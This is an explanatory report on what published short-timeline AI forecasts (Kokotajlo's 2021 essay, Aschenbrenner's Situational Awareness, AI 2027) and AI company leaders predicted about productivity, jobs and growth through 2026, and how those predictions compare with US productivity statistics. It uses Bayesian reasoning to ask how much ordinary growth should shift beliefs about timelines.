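# What short-timeline AI forecasts predicted about productivity statistics, 2023–2026

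## Productivity statistics and the likelihood ratio

Productivity statistics measure how much an economy produces from the work and equipment that go into it. AI has advanced very fast since 2023, and some forecasters expect it to match people at nearly all cognitive work by about 2030, but productivity growth in the United States has stayed within its historical range. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is ordinary by postwar standards. People disagree about whether this should make anyone doubt the forecasts. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February 2026 that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026), and left open whether the gains were late or were not coming. In 2020, the AI forecaster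 Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is "overrated" as a guide to AI timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability. He thought AI might take over before growth sped up, and if so, an ordinary figure for 2026 is weak evidence for or against short timelines.

### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

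Labor productivity is real (inflation-adjusted) output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked by employees, business owners and unpaid family members (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The series people usually cite covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and private households.

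Suppose a laundry washes 1,000 shirts in 100 hours of work one year and 1,030 shirts in 101 hours the next. Its labor productivity has grown by 2%, from 10 shirts an hour to about 10.2. Suppose it also has 4% more machinery, and that wages make up 60% of its costs and machinery the other 40%. Then its combined inputs have grown by 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2%. Output grew by 3%, and the extra hour and machinery don't account for about 0.8 points of that. This remainder is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined inputs. The other 1.2 points of the 2% growth in labor productivity came from giving each worker more machinery, which economists call capital deepening.

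The national accounts work the same way, with inputs weighted by their share of total costs. In 2025 output in the private nonfarm business sector rose 2.6% and combined inputs rose 1.7%, so TFP rose 0.8% after rounding, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). Labor productivity in that sector rose 2.2%. The bureau attributes 0.8 points of this to TFP, 0.9 to capital and 0.4 to changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce. (Rounding again accounts for the missing tenth.)

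A boom in data center construction can raise labor productivity through capital deepening even if nobody has found a better way of producing anything. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2025) warns that a temporary surge of investment can give a misleading picture of where an economy is heading, and reports that economists generally regard TFP as the best proxy for technological progress. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical notes*, TFP also reflects factors such as efficiency improvements, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. Both measures can also miss output. Sytsma notes that when a company gives a chatbot away, most of its value to users never enters GDP.

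### Quarterly rates and yearly changes

The same release often contains two growth rates that seem to contradict each other. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had increased 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, and also that it had increased 1.9% from a year earlier. The 4.9% is an annualized rate. Productivity rose about 1.2% during the quarter, and a full year of growth at that pace would compound to about 4.9% (1.012⁴ ≈ 1.049). The 1.9% is a four-quarter change, which compares the quarter with the same quarter a year before. Productivity had also grown at an annualized 4.1% in the second quarter of 2025, so it must have fallen slightly over the two quarters before that.

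Annualized quarterly productivity growth is volatile. It was 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, revised down from a first estimate of 0.8% (Quartz, 2026), but was back up to 3.6% by the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Someone could therefore choose a single quarter to support a claim that there was an AI boom or that there wasn't. Four-quarter growth barely changed, from 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 to 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

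Revisions are another reason not to give much weight to a single quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that its third estimate of a quarter's productivity growth falls between 1.0 point below and 1.4 points above its first about 80% of the time. When the bureau raised its figure for the second quarter of 2025 from 3.3% to 4.1%, the four-quarter change stayed at 1.5%. A forecast about the economy over several years should therefore be tested against growth over several years.

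### Short timelines, long timelines and the years between

Whether growth of about 2% counts against short timelines depends on what "short" means. In a short-timeline world, AI can do nearly all cognitive work by the end of 2030. In a long-timeline world, it can't do so before 2040. Both definitions concern what AI can do, whereas productivity statistics reflect what businesses have gained from using it. AI could be able to do an accountant's entire job a year or more before many firms gave it that job. Much of the dispute is about how long this delay would be.

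Many forecasts fall between 2031 and 2039, but they are easy to overlook because the livelier argument is between people who expect AI to match humans in 2028 and people who think the whole idea is silly. For example, Kokotajlo calculated that David Roodman's model, which extrapolates the growth of the world economy, implied a median date of 2037 for transformative AI, though he cautioned against using the model that way. Disappointing growth up to 2026 might be a good reason to move a forecast from 2029 to 2034, but not to 2045. Treating "not by 2030" as "not before 2040" overstates what the statistics can establish.

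### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds. Someone who gives short timelines a 30% chance and long timelines 70%, leaving out the middle years for simplicity, has odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data in a short-timeline world divided by the probability of the same data in a long-timeline world. In symbols:

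P(short | data) / P(long | data) = [P(short) / P(long)] × [P(data | short) / P(data | long)]

where P(data | short) means the probability of the data if the world is a short-timeline one. A ratio below 1 favors long timelines, a ratio above 1 favors short ones, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the data are no help in telling the two apart.

If the likelihood ratio is 0.5, the observed productivity growth was half as likely in a short-timeline world as in a long-timeline one, and the odds of a short timeline fall from 0.429 to 0.214. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 0.214 / 1.214, or about 18%. The same calculation can be done by counting 100 possible worlds, 30 with short timelines and 70 with long ones. If growth like that observed occurs in 40% of the short-timeline worlds and 80% of the long-timeline worlds, it occurs in 12 and 56 worlds respectively.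 Short timelines therefore make up 12 of the 68 worlds with such growth, or about 18%.

This is a real change of mind, but someone who started at 30% still has to take short timelines seriously. A ratio of 0.9 would have taken the same person only to 28%, while a ratio of about 0.1 would have taken them to 4%. The size of the change therefore depends almost entirely on the ratio, and choosing a ratio requires judging what statistics we would have expected if short timelines were right and if they were wrong.

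The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed growth is if timelines are short with how probable it is if they are long. People often consider only the first probability, reasoning that growth this ordinary would be surprising if AI were about to match human workers. But any fairly specific outcome is improbable in both cases. Suppose one short-timeline world in five would have produced this growth, and one long-timeline world in four. The ratio is then 0.8, which lowers a 30% probability of short timelines only to about 26%.

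Including the middle years again can also change the answer. Suppose the 100 worlds are 30 short, 40 middle and 30 long. If the middle worlds produce ordinary growth 80% of the time, as the long ones do, the chance of short timelines falls to 18%, as before. If they produce it only 40% of the time, as the short ones do, the data also count against the middle worlds, and the chance falls only to 23%. The likelihood ratio between short and long is 0.5 in both cases.

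### What people mean by "null"

A good deal of confusion comes from the word "null", which people apply to at least three situations.

Whether productivity growth has picked up depends on the comparison. In an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson finds growth of about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, against about 1.5% in the 2010s, which is a clear rise. In *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, the economist Dean Baker compares recent years with the peak of the Internet boom, when the five-year average passed 3.5%, and is unimpressed. Both comparisons are fair, but neither has much to do with AI as such.

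Others grant that productivity has risen but cannot trace the rise to AI. Syverson notes that the pickup began while AI investment was still small relative to the economy, so AI is unlikely to have started it alone. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI. He reports in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that none of them predicted which industries' productivity sped up through 2024. This is a null result, meaning that any AI effect on productivity could not be told apart from zero. Productivity could still have grown briskly, so it is a mistake to report the result as "productivity failed to grow".

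Some studies are too imprecise to detect an effect even if one exists. A study might estimate that AI adds 0.2 percentage points to growth each year, with a margin of error of 0.6 points either way. That range includes zero, so the headline will be that the researchers found nothing, but it also includes 0.8 points, which would be a big effect for the US economy. The study would be strong evidence against short timelines if they implied a contribution of 3 points by now. If they implied half a point, it would be hardly any evidence at all, because an inconclusive result would be likely whether or not short timelines were correct, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

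Syverson found that sectors that had adopted more AI saw a larger pickup in their contribution to growth, but with so few sectors the pattern could have been chance. Leaving out retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI, more than doubled the correlation. Dropping an awkward data point is risky, as Syverson admits, but a result that depends this much on one sector can't support a confident "no effect" either. According to CSIS, Luck's finding rules out effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024, but leaves room for large gains inside particular firms that the aggregate data cannot yet show.

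### Why predictions must come before the data

The obvious way to estimate the probability of the data in a short-timeline world is to use what people who expected short timelines predicted. A prediction counts only if they wrote it before the data arrived.

An exchange from August 2025 shows why it is hard to establish what people predicted once the results are known. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued that nearly half of US workers had adopted large language models, yet productivity growth was lower than in 2020. In Chollet's view, this undercut claims from 2023 that the models would make people ten times as productive. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that tenfold gains were never the consensus in 2023, when people were still debating whether the models could reason at all. TBPN Digest's *AI productivity gains not showing up in economic data* (2025), which summarizes the exchange,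 describes a disagreement over what people had promised and when. Both sides already knew the productivity figures, so their memories can't settle the disagreement, though documents from 2023 might.

Hindsight can push the likelihood ratio either way. In the earlier example, ordinary growth had a 40% chance in a short-timeline world and an 80% chance in a long-timeline one. After seeing the figures, a believer in short timelines may decide that slow adoption was always to be expected, and raise the 40% to 80%. The ratio becomes 1, and the believer stays at 30% whatever the economy does. A critic may decide that the believers had promised a boom, and cut the 40% to 8%. The ratio is then 0.1, and the believers look badly wrong. Both people could be making an honest mistake, because it is hard to recall how uncertain an outcome seemed before it was known.

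The rule allows some claims that productivity is a poor guide. Kokotajlo argued this in 2020, well before there was any disappointing growth to explain away, so his argument counts as a real prediction, or at least as a real refusal to make one. The same argument would deserve more suspicion if it first appeared in 2026.

A forecast from mid-2025 deserves no credit for matching growth in 2024. A forecast from late December 2025 is a borderline case for third-quarter productivity. Because of a government shutdown, the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not publish that figure until January 8, 2026, but the output figures for the quarter were already available, so a forecaster could have seen them and guessed the rest. Choosing which old forecasts to count after seeing which ones did well also introduces hindsight, even when every text is properly dated. Many forecasts never mention productivity,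 so an analyst has to work out now what they implied. In those cases, the best protection against hindsight is to start from what the forecast did say about AI's abilities and use, and to give a range wide enough to include answers the analyst would rather not get.

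## What published scenarios said about the economy through 2026

The most detailed short-timeline forecasts are scenarios, which narrate the future year by year. Three well-known ones cover some or all of 2023 to 2026: an essay by Kokotajlo from 2021, one by Leopold Aschenbrenner from 2024, and a longer scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. None gave a figure for productivity growth in those years. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay comes closest, because he wrote that AI would not have sped up world economic growth by 2026. For the other two, readers have to infer the effect on productivity from passages about jobs, investment and share prices.

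### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), posted more than a year before ChatGPT came out, is an imaginary history of the next five years. Kokotajlo wrote each year's events as if his predictions for the earlier years had come true. He posted the story up to 2026 and meant to continue until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", so the published part covers the years leading up to the transformation he expected.

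The economy plays a small part in Kokotajlo's scenario. In 2023 AI companies earn enough to recoup their training costs within a year or so, and venture capital pours into new apps, most of which don't work yet. In 2024 the hype fades, and any boost to GDP growth from AI is "too small to detect, at least for now". By 2026 AI assistants can finally do serious economic tasks, the stock market is "going crazy" about AI products, and some workers have lost their jobs to automation. Yet world GDP growth has not accelerated, just as the Internet did not accelerate it. The economy is doing well, but in a way that's "not that different from what happened many times in history".

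This is an early example of what can be called the late-diffusion variant of short timelines, in which economy-wide productivity hardly changes until AI has matched people, or later. It fits the record so far, including Luck's null result for US industries. If AI turned out to have caused much of the pickup in US productivity since mid-2022, Kokotajlo would have been a little too pessimistic about the economy, but US figures alone wouldn't refute his claim, which was about world GDP.

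Kokotajlo revisited the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Collier raised the common complaint that people with short timelines forget how slowly things happen in the physical world. Kokotajlo replied that he had specifically predicted no GDP growth from AI by 2026, and that if anything he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, and he thought the number was already in the billions. Collier's example of chip factories supported the complaint better. Kokotajlo had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but almost all were late, and he agreed that he had probably overestimated how fast companies could build them.

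In the same interview he criticized economists who think that even superintelligence could not push economic growth above 10% a year. So his forecast of no acceleration by 2026 did not come from doubts about how much AI could eventually raise growth.

He was right that growth would not accelerate by 2026, but that is no reason to prefer short timelines, because somebody who thought human-level AI was a century away would have predicted the same. It does show that at least one prominent forecaster with short timelines expected ordinary growth and wrote that down five years in advance.

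But people still read the 2021 essay because so much of it came true. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the post that launched the essay's successor, opens with the joke that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists some of his mistakes. Hardly anyone would remember an equally careful scenario that predicted a productivity boom in 2025, so one accurate essay doesn't show what people with short timelines generally expected.

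### Aschenbrenner on integration work

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, Axios (2024) called the essay a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley but warned that it relied on "lots of speculation and projection".

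Leopold Aschenbrenner's central forecast was that artificial general intelligence was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The abstract of his September 2024 talk, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), summarizes the argument. The computing power used for leading models was growing roughly threefold a year, or about half an order of magnitude, and better algorithms were adding about as much again, for a combined tenfold increase each year. Growth of this kind had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler in four years, and he expected another jump of the same size by 2027.

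He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out a project. According to Oscar's digest of the essay, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, the result would be more like an AI substitute for a remote worker than a much smarter ChatGPT.

This matters for productivity because a chatbot and a remote worker require very different amounts of work from the business that uses them. An insurer that wants a chatbot to help with claims has to connect the chatbot to its records, decide who checks the answers, and redesign the process around what the chatbot can and can't do. Aschenbrenner called this tedious integration work "schlep". An AI that could join the company like a new remote employee, with a login and a manager, would need much less of it.

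He thought it plausible that businesses would still be fitting older models into their work when the AI remote worker arrived, because that integration could take longer than the technical progress. The economic value of AI would then jump, after a long period of falling short of what the models could do. He did not estimate the size of the gains before or after the jump.

If he was right, weak productivity figures up to 2026 are about what we should expect, even with AGI a year away. Slow adoption by insurers would not delay AGI much, because in his account AI speeds up further AI progress mainly by automating research inside the AI companies, which have strong reasons to adopt their own models quickly.

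Aschenbrenner's argument could still fail, though it is fair to be a bit suspicious of it because it explains away disappointing numbers until a sudden jump. He made it in June 2024, before most of the relevant data existed. If AI remote workers become widely available and cheap, and productivity then grows at 2% for years, integration work can't be the explanation he thought it was. A smooth rise in productivity as firms adopted better chatbots would also have counted against a jump.

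### What happens by late 2026 in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 3, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company, from mid-2025 through the arrival of superintelligence and beyond.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the AI agents of 2025 are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. They struggle to gain wide adoption, though many companies find some use for them. By early 2026, "savvy people" have automated the routine parts of their own jobs. According to a footnote, during 2025 AI companies' revenues triple, OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion, and annual spending on data centers doubles to $400 billion.

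AI 2027 describes late 2026 under the heading "AI Takes Some Jobs". In the scenario, AI has begun to replace some workers but has also created new jobs. The stock market has risen 30% during 2026, led by the fictional AI company OpenBrain, the chip designer Nvidia and the companies that have made the best use of AI assistants. The job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil" because AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches, while people who can manage teams of AIs are making a lot of money. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington. The Department of Defense has begun buying directly from OpenBrain, but bureaucracy slows integration.

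The online edition of *AI 2027* adds a panel of figures for 2026. OpenBrain's revenue is $35 billion for the year, AI takes up 2.5% of US power capacity, and all the AI computing hardware in use worldwide is worth about $1 trillion. (This last figure is a stock that has built up over several years. It is easy to mistake for a year's spending.)

*AI 2027* gives no figure for GDP growth or productivity growth in 2025 or 2026, in either its main text or its footnotes. Its financial projections are in a supplement, the *Compute Forecast*, and cover only the leading company's training runs, costs, revenue and electricity use. The supplement does not estimate how these would affect the rest of the economy.

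AI 2027's silence on productivity statistics is most naturally read as an expectation that AI's effect on the national figures by the end of 2026 would be somewhere between nothing and an amount economists could still argue about. The silence doesn't amount to a forecast of exactly zero, because the data center spending alone would add something to labor productivity through capital deepening, and the 30% rise in the stock market suggests that investors in the story expect large profits. But AI 2027 aims to be as concrete as possible, even giving the size of a protest, so it would very likely have mentioned a visible productivity boom in 2026 if the scenario included one.

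### When growth arrives in *AI 2027*

The scenario's events in 2027 support this reading. By March, OpenBrain has an AI that can do any coding task its best engineers can, and by September it has one that is better than any human at AI research. In a footnote to the events of October, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by 1% over the previous twelve months but is "well within its historic range", and economists "remain split" on how AI is affecting employment.

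In the scenario, October 2027 is two months before AI surpasses the best people at every cognitive task. If economists still can't agree about jobs at that point, a clear sign of AI in the 2026 productivity figures would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the scenario. Output per hour could rise steeply while unemployment stayed normal, but the scenario plainly depicts a world in which the usual statistics lag far behind what AI can do.

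The first statement about growth in AI 2027 is for December 2027, when GDP is "ballooning" and the holiday mood is one of "incredible optimism". By mid-2028, in the ending where the race continues, GDP growth is "stratospheric", and networks of robot factories could double their output in about a year. AI 2027 gives no percentage for either date.

They also described that December as probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. The US government normally publishes its first estimate of fourth-quarter GDP in late January, so if the boom began in that quarter, the official figures would have confirmed it about a month too late to serve as a warning. This is an extreme form of the late-diffusion variant, and it is close to what Kokotajlo had argued in 2020.

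### How the statements have turned out

*AI 2027* gives a number for only one forecast about the wider economy in 2026, a 30% rise in the stock market, and it looks much too high. In late February, the S&P 500 index of large US companies was almost exactly where it had ended 2025, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. The more technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite ended 2025 at about 23,240, so a 30% rise would have taken it above 30,000. After the market fell on December 4, it stood at 24,187, a gain of about 4%, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Even at its October record of roughly 27,600, it was up only about 19%.

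This miss is weak evidence about AI, because share prices also depend on interest rates, politics and how much optimism investors had already priced in. AI progress can lower share prices as well as raise them. The Kent Clark Center reports that software companies' shares had fallen a third below a recent peak, partly because new tools such as the coding agent Claude Code made investors fear for the companies' business models. A 30% rise also would not have implied any particular rate of productivity growth.

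The table lists the main economic statements. Kokotajlo made those from August 2021, Aschenbrenner made the one from June 2024, and the *AI 2027* team made the rest.

| Statement | Date made | Date due | Does it imply a productivity figure? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any effect of AI on GDP is too small to detect | August 2021 | 2024 | Yes: no measurable effect | Consistent with US industry data through 2024 |
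| AI products have not accelerated world GDP growth | August 2021 | 2026 | Yes: no acceleration from AI | Consistent so far; US productivity growth is ordinary, though above its 2010s rate |
| The stock market is "going crazy" about AI products | August 2021 | 2026 | No | Broadly right until October 2026, when technology shares peaked and then fell |
| Integration work may outlast technical progress, so AI's economic value may jump | June 2024 | About 2027 | Only loosely: gains before the jump fall short of what AI could deliver | Not yet due |
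| AI agents struggle to get widespread use | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | No, but it suggests a small effect | Correct, by the authors' own grading |
| The leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | April 2025 | June 2025 | No | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | April 2025 | End of 2026 | No | Nasdaq up about 4% by December 4 |
| AI takes some jobs and creates others; junior software engineers' job market is in turmoil | April 2025 | Late 2026 | No | Hard to mark, since the authors set no threshold |
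| AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs of 2024 | April 2025 | October 2027 | Indirectly: a reader would have to estimate it | Not yet due |
| GDP is "ballooning" | April 2025 | December 2027 | Yes, but without a number | Not yet due |

Only the first two rows contain specific predictions about growth that have come due, and both predictions were that AI's effect would not show. The scenarios therefore offer little support for the claim that they predicted a productivity boom by 2026. But two of the three never committed to an ordinary 2026 either, so the ordinary figures don't count as a success for those two.

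### The authors' grading of 2025

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the actual pace of change in 2025 with the pace predicted in the group's own *AI 2027* scenario. A score of 1 means that a quantity was changing at the predicted pace, and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI, the leading company, was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two months later, but OpenAI took until October, about six months. Its valuation therefore rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

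The AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions in *AI 2027* ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the team averaged within each category first and then across categories. This gave between 58% and 66%. The team was grading its own forecast, which is reason for some suspicion, but it chose the less flattering method and explained why.

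The categories were these:

- **Benchmarks.** The team had predicted 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- **Coding time horizon**, meaning the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete reliably. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.
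- **Revenue and valuation.** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation lagged.
- **Computing power.** Growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest single training run.
- **AI research uplift**, meaning how many times faster AI research goes with AI help. This scored only 17%, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point, as they explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts.

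The graded predictions did not include economy-wide productivity, GDP, employment or the stock market. The AI Futures Project had made no productivity forecast to grade, but it also left productivity out of the indicators it planned to follow during 2026, which were research uplift, company revenues and valuations, coding time horizons and other benchmarks. It called revenues and valuations "decent indicators of the real-world value that AI is providing". They are a reasonable choice for early signals, since a company knows its sales long before a statistical agency can say what its customers gained. But with productivity left out, a disappointing productivity figure could not have affected the 65%.

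The qualitative part of the grading comes closest to an economic judgment. There, the authors found most of their predictions on pace. They marked as correct their claim that adoption would be slow, with general-purpose agents struggling to get widespread use in 2025.

In the scenario, progress from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, so it begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), at the end of 2027, and reach superintelligence in about mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for this it moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

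If events kept moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, as measured for 2025, then December 2026, 20 months after publication, corresponds to month 13 of *AI 2027*, or May 2026. At that point in the scenario, AI has not yet started to take jobs, and the year's stock market boom is unfinished. The 2025 pace may not have held through 2026, but if it did, most of what the scenario describes for late 2026 would not be due until the second half of 2027. The absence of a visible effect on productivity today would then be even less surprising under the forecast than its original dates suggested.

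### The most likely year and the median

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (their mode). Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a clarifying note because many readers had taken the title to mean that they expected AGI in 2027.

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be years away from their median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 20%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2030. This forecaster could write a scenario set in 2027 in good faith while thinking that AGI will probably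 arrive later, if at all.

The dates also moved during the writing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began. Lifland's own median was later, and at publication it was 2030 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply.

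*AI 2027* describes a fast path even by its authors' standards. If they pictured no obvious effect on national productivity in 2026, with superintelligence a year away, a world that reaches it in 2030 should show even less effect in 2026, because its AI would be less capable that year. A slower path would give businesses more time to absorb each new model, so productivity might pick up well before AGI, but most of that extra time would come after 2026.

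Kokotajlo's and Lifland's timelines got longer over 2025. By February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's median was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. They guessed that it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

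Adding medians is only roughly valid, but it puts Kokotajlo's central estimate for superintelligence around 2030, close to the boundary of a short-timeline world, and Lifland's around 2033 to 2035. On Lifland's estimate, AI would presumably be able to do nearly all cognitive work some time before superintelligence, but probably not by 2030. Lifland co-wrote the best-known short-timeline scenario, but his central forecast falls between short and long timelines, so a likelihood ratio that compares only those two extremes does not test it.

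## What AI company leaders projected

AI company leaders have been more willing than the scenario writers to make numerical forecasts about the economy, but most of their deadlines fall after 2026. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) defends forecasters of explosive growth by arguing that their claims are about trajectories, not about 2026. This is nearly right, but the main exceptions are Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who made a forecast about companies' output in 2025, and Elon Musk, who forecast double-digit growth by mid-2027 at the latest.

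### Altman on agents in 2025

Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". The forecast has a clear deadline but no stated probability, and "may" could mean a 20% chance or a 70% one. Altman also did not say how many companies' output would change, or by how much.

Altman was right that agents would start work in 2025, at least in software, but it's unclear whether they materially changed what many companies produced. By January 2026, AI was writing all or almost all of the code for some people, including engineers at Anthropic, according to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. More code doesn't necessarily mean more output, though, because customers pay for working products. The AI Futures Project found in its grading that agents struggled to gain wide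 use outside software.

National statistics can't show whether agents materially changed some companies' output. If companies producing 2% of US output used agents to raise their output by 10%, they would consider the change material, but national output would rise by only 0.2%, too little to detect in the statistics.

### Abilities and statistics

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its rivals would "probably" have an AI that year that could work as a sort of mid-level engineer, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports. He was forecasting an ability, which one can check by giving an AI a mid-level engineer's tasks. Zuckerberg was close on writing code but too early on the rest of the job. In January 2026, Amodei still expected that AI might "soon" do everything a software engineer does.

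Even a perfect forecast of this kind is little help in predicting productivity, because the effect of the same AI on output depends on how much firms use it. Suppose programmers earn 3% of all wages, and AI can double the speed of everything they do. If every firm used it fully, national output would rise by about 3%. If only a fifth of firms used it, and for only half of a programmer's work, each programmer at those firms would get about a third more done, and national output would rise by 0.2%.

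Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be more capable than everyone in only one or two years, but that it would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlights this contrast. The longer range allows for slow adoption, which he thinks will take years in some places.

### Amodei on growth

Amodei gave no dates for the faster growth he described. In May 2025 he described to Axios a world where "the economy grows at 10% a year" and 20% of people have no job, which Axios presented as one very possible scenario. In January 2026 he wrote that sustained GDP growth of 10–20% a year "may be possible". He was much surer that AI would speed up growth, calling a much faster rate "almost guaranteed".

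The 2026 statistics could not contradict any of these projections. Some economists think the projected numbers are wrong for any date in the next decade. According to Fortune (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed forecasts of double-digit growth, pointing out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would require growth of 16.6% a year. Anthropic's own economists have avoided committing to one number. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* introduces their scenario tool, which lets readers enter their own predictions about AI's abilities and see the economy that would result.

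### Amodei on jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*), which rules out the earliest date but not the later ones.

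Some critics took Amodei to be describing the present. He complained that they had missed his range of dates, and agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. Research at Anthropic in 2026 supports this view, finding no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, though it found hints that firms had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed jobs. A brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research likewise describes a generally softer labor market rather than AI-driven job losses.

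Amodei's language has shifted several times. Axios reported him saying that AI could "wipe out" the jobs. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote of "displacing" them in one place and "disrupting" them in another, though a disrupted job need not disappear. In May 2026, he told an audience in New York that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, treats this as a change of story and suggests that either new evidence or the political damage from frightening people could explain it.

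Amodei softened his emphasis for about a month, but he doesn't appear to have withdrawn the forecast. He had made the same 90% argument in January, as a description of what happens partway through automation, when machines make the remaining human work more valuable. He said this would stop being true once machines could do nearly everything, and that he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the usual pattern of recovery. Even in May he warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause big disruption. Lichtenberg reports that in June Amodei was arguing that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

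But his own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI. Both forecasts could be right if the job losses come between mid-2027 and 2030.

### From jobs to productivity

Amodei's jobs forecast pairs the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs with unemployment of 10% to 20%. These figures are consistent only if he counts a great many jobs as entry-level or expects losses elsewhere too. For unemployment to rise from about 4% to 20%, roughly 16% of the labor force would have to lose their jobs and find no others. If all of them came from the lost half of entry-level white-collar jobs, such jobs would have to make up nearly a third of the labor force today. For unemployment to reach 10%, they would have to make up about an eighth.

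Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 20% over five years, while the size of the labor force and the hours per worker stay constant. Employment would fall by a sixth. If AI did the work of the people who lost their jobs, output would stay the same and output per hour would rise 20%, or about 3.7% a year. If the economy instead grew 10% a year, as in Amodei's scenario, output per hour would grow about 14% a year. But if the unemployed cut their spending so much that output fell in proportion to employment, output per hour wouldn't grow at all.

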